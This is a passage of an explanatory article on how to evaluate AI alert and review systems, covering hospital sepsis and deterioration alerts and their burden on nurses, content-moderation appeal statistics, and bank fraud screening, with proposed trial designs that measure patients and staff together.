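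The alert may also have done some harm. Patients on wards with the alert were more likely to start dialysis or similar kidney treatment and to catch *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

SCREEN recorded part of the burden on staff. About 15% of patients on wards with the alert triggered it, typically three times each, and nurses acknowledged it for 73% of those patients. These figures don't include how long each response took or what nurses put off in order to respond.

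Smaller trials have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews one with 142 intensive care patients, in which a charge nurse received sepsis alerts by telephone. The death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower than with the hospital's existing alert, a difference so large that chance probably explains part of it. In another trial, of 1,331 visits to children's emergency departments, 39.0% of patients received early treatment with a visible alert and 38.9% without one.

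Hospitals can also send AI alerts to physicians without involving nurses. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial of 15,965 patients in which software read heart traces and directly warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. The alerts reduced deaths, the trial's main outcome.

### One Epic score, two ways to respond

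Stanford and the New Jersey hospital group RWJBarnabas Health both used Epic's Deterioration Index, which scores each patient every 15 minutes on their risk of becoming seriously ill, but they sent the alerts to different people.

When a patient's score reached 65 out of 100 at Stanford, an alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who then met briefly and worked through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo et al., 2024) compared patients just above this threshold with patients just below it. A patient who scores 66 is probably about as ill as one who scores 64, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is likely to come from the alert. This method, called regression discontinuity, is more convincing than simply comparing patients with and without alerts, but its results apply only to patients near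 the threshold.

The alert reduced the share of these patients who needed a rapid response team, had to move to intensive care or suffered a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. With only 963 patients in the main analysis, the true reduction could have been from about 1 to 20 points. Hakimzada notes that deaths did not fall, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

RWJBarnabas sent its most urgent alerts straight to rapid response teams, which bring critical care staff to the bedside. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that a committee chose these teams to receive the alerts, rather than the bedside nurse or the attending physician, after adjusting the alert because it was too sensitive. The hospitals' study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. The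 share of these patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026).

After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of death fell by 18%. That would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, so roughly a quarter of the raw fall probably came from differences between the patients.

The rapid response teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. If the alerts caused both this increase and the fall in deaths, the teams attended about four extra stays for each death prevented, which most people would consider worthwhile. But a hospital that didn't enlarge its team would have to take that time from other patients.

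A rapid response call counts as a bad outcome in the Stanford study and as part of the treatment in the New Jersey one. At Stanford, work moved from the rapid response team to the ward's nurse and physician, while in New Jersey the team took on the extra work. Neither study's figures include the total time staff spent.

The New Jersey hospitals also trained clinicians and monitored how the alerts performed. Senior author Stephen O'Mahony said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". That supports the view that results depend on how hospitals organise the work, so another hospital can't expect the same benefit just from switching on the score.

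### How COMPOSER decides that it doesn't know

COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego, tries to save nurses time by staying silent about patients it can't assess. Shashikumar and colleagues describe how it handles each hourly update:

1. The model compresses the patient's test results, vital signs and the timing of the measurements into a short list of numbers, in a way that limits the effect of missing data.
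2. A "conformal" check compares this list with two reference sets of earlier cases, one with sepsis and one without.
3. If the patient is too unlike the cases in both sets, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.
4. Otherwise, a neural network estimates the risk of sepsis, and a score above the threshold sends an alert to the nurse.

In the standard form of conformal prediction, the software gives each case a score for how unusual it is. It then calculates

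$$p=\frac{1+m}{1+n}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases in the reference set and $m$ is the number that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If 19 of 999 reference cases are at least as unusual, $p$ is 2%. A designer who had set the cut-off at 5% would reject the patient as too unfamiliar. A higher cut-off would reject more patients, which would avoid more false alarms but leave more people without a score.

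The "indeterminate" label could hide a patient who has sepsis. In a typical test group, about 1% of patients with sepsis were indeterminate throughout the period when the model should have caught them. Most of the others got a score at some point, because the model checks again every hour.

### What happened to San Diego's patients

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis who arrived in the 705 days before the alert began with 1,152 who arrived in the 145 days after. They estimated that the alert lowered the death rate by 1.9 percentage points, which would mean 22 more survivors in those five months.

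The death rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The estimate is larger because the researchers' statistical model predicted that deaths would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from that predicted rise. The prediction may be right, since it accounted for the season and how ill patients were, but both emergency departments started using the alert, so neither could serve as a comparison.

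The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers also didn't examine what happened to patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alarm. The number of alerts per nurse was low, so any benefit probably took little of the nurses' time.

University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* describes CHARTwatch, a tool at a Toronto hospital that warns physicians and nurses about patients at risk of dying or needing intensive care. The 26% comes from comparing one ward before and after it got the tool. Kosmidis and colleagues report that the estimate was 21% when the researchers also allowed for changes on wards without the tool, with a plausible range from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. CHARTwatch may well save lives, but a before-and-after result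 with no comparison group makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The New Jersey result has the same weakness, because better staffing or treatment could also have lowered deaths over the same period.

San Diego has since added a large language model to COMPOSER. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version works. A risk score of 0.75 or more still triggers an alert immediately. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model reads the patient's notes for symptoms, and other software uses these to rank possible diagnoses. The nurse gets an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

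In 754 emergency visits in 2024, the new version caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same as the old one, but 58.2% of its alerts were correct, up from 25.1%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about 16 a day to 4. Two clinicians who reviewed 50 of the remaining false alarms agreed that 31 of the patients might have had a bacterial infection, so some of these alerts could still have been useful.

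This version sends its uncertain cases to another model before any person sees them, as some banks now do with AI agents. Nurses benefit from fewer false alarms. The researchers tested accuracy, not survival, so it is still unknown whether patients do better than with the original COMPOSER.

### Why appeal figures don't measure moderators' work

Platforms publish how many posts they remove, how many authors appeal and how many posts they restore. The pandemic created something close to an experiment in spring 2020, when YouTube had fewer reviewers and let its software remove more videos without human review. Removals nearly doubled from the first quarter to the second, reaching about 11.4 million. The share of appealed removals that YouTube reversed rose from about 25% to about 50%.

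This suggests that reviewers had been preventing many wrongful removals. But YouTube had also decided to remove too much rather than too little while it was short of reviewers, so the figures reflect both the loss of reviewers and a stricter policy. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the rest.

The reversal rate can change even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and reviews every appeal correctly. If 30% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform gets 480 appeals and reverses 62.5% of them. If it then makes appealing easier and those shares rise to 60% and 10%, it gets 1,500 appeals and reverses 40%. Its reversal rate looks better, but it is no more accurate than before, and its moderators have about three times as many appeals to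 review.

Overall error figures are also hard to interpret, because a platform that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer by mistake, whoever reviews them. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. It then stopped using software to search for less serious violations, and later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Meta also reported that bullying and harassment had become slightly more common on Facebook, which a count of wrongful removals would not show.

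To isolate the effect of human review, a platform could send moderators a random half of the posts its software was unsure about and let the software decide the rest. Independent experts would then judge both sets without knowing which decisions moderators had made. The platform would also have to measure how many posts were left up by mistake and how long people could see them, because a correct decision after two days may come too late to help anyone.

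### Fraud prevented and customers blocked

Banks' published figures have a similar gap. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, says banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, while criminals stole £722 million. Banks therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attempted fraud by value. But the £1.45 billion covers every kind of protection, from passwords to analysts' phone calls, and the figures don't include legitimate payments that banks blocked.

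Counting only the fraud prevented can make human review look harmful. In a hypothetical example, software blocks 1,000 payments of £200 each, of which 100 are fraudulent. Without review, the bank prevents £20,000 of fraud and turns away 900 honest customers. If analysts review the payments, they release 800 honest ones and, by mistake, 10 fraudulent ones. Their review costs the bank £2,000 and spares 800 customers a blocked payment, but a report on losses prevented would show only the fall from £20,000 to £18,000.

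The best field comparison of decisions made with and without a person is still Michigan's review of the MiDAS cases, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Most precise claims about fraud deferral come from simulations, such as the tests of DeCCaF, which used synthetic analysts. Simulations can show that one way of assigning cases beats another under certain assumptions, but not how many real customers get their money back or spend an afternoon sorting out a blocked card.

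### Measuring patients and staff together

A system can help the public while burdening staff. Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California use a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, and nurses at a remote centre screen its alerts before contacting the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that patients who triggered an alert were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients in a comparison group. Elven Mitchell, who works at a Kaiser hospital in the same region, complained of spending close to an hour on false alerts from a central team. Even if that complaint concerns the same system, it is compatible with the lower death rate.

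Few studies could confirm this, because most follow either the patients or the staff. Kosmidis and colleagues recommend measuring workload, the number of alerts and how often staff override them alongside patients' outcomes. One study they review, in South Korea, did track what nurses did. After some of the study's 12 units began using a tool that predicts falls, their nurses took on extra work by carrying out more preventive measures. The benefit to patients was modest. The rate of falls dropped at first, but the rate of injuries from falls did not.

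Another study they review measured how quickly nurses opened patients' messages when software moved urgent ones up the queue. During business hours, nurses opened urgent messages 9 minutes sooner, relative to less urgent ones. Nurses received no additional messages. Part of the gap could have come from less urgent messages waiting longer, since moving one message up pushes others down.

Two trials come close to the right design for studying alerts. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists 25,668 patients, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* describes a companion trial of hospital inpatients. Both randomly assign each patient's sepsis alert to go to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither. But the same nurse may look after patients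 from all four groups, so the trials can't easily show how each arrangement affects a nurse's shift.

A trial that measured both would need to assign whole wards to each condition. One group would run the model silently, a second would send alerts to bedside nurses with the usual staffing, and a third would do the same but add enough staff to cover the expected work. A fourth could send alerts to a rapid response team. The trial should last at least a year, because staff may respond eagerly to a new alert and then tire of it.

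For patients, the researchers would count all deaths within 30 days, including those in intensive care, and unnecessary antibiotics. They would also check whether patients without alerts got their medicines late, since nurses who respond to false alarms have less time for other patients. For staff, they would record the minutes spent on each alert, missed breaks and overtime. They would also record how often nurses disagreed with an alert, whether they could act on their disagreement, and whom the hospital named as responsible when something went wrong.

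Measuring workload would add little to the size of such a trial. A common rule of thumb for the number of observations needed in each group is

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference the researchers want to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies. The SCREEN team hoped to detect a fall in deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%, which by this rule takes about 9,700 patients in each group. They planned for 65,250 in total, partly because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. To detect a difference of 10 minutes of work per shift, if the standard deviation is 30 minutes, the rule gives only 144 shifts in each group. Nurses on the same ward also resemble one another, so the real number would be higher, but a trial large enough to study deaths would include many thousands of shifts.

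Comparing the second and third groups would be especially useful. If patients did equally well in both, but nurses with the usual staffing skipped breaks and stayed late, the alert would be saving lives partly through the nurses' extra work. If patients did better only on the wards with extra staff, a hospital that bought the model without hiring more staff might pay for a benefit its patients never get.
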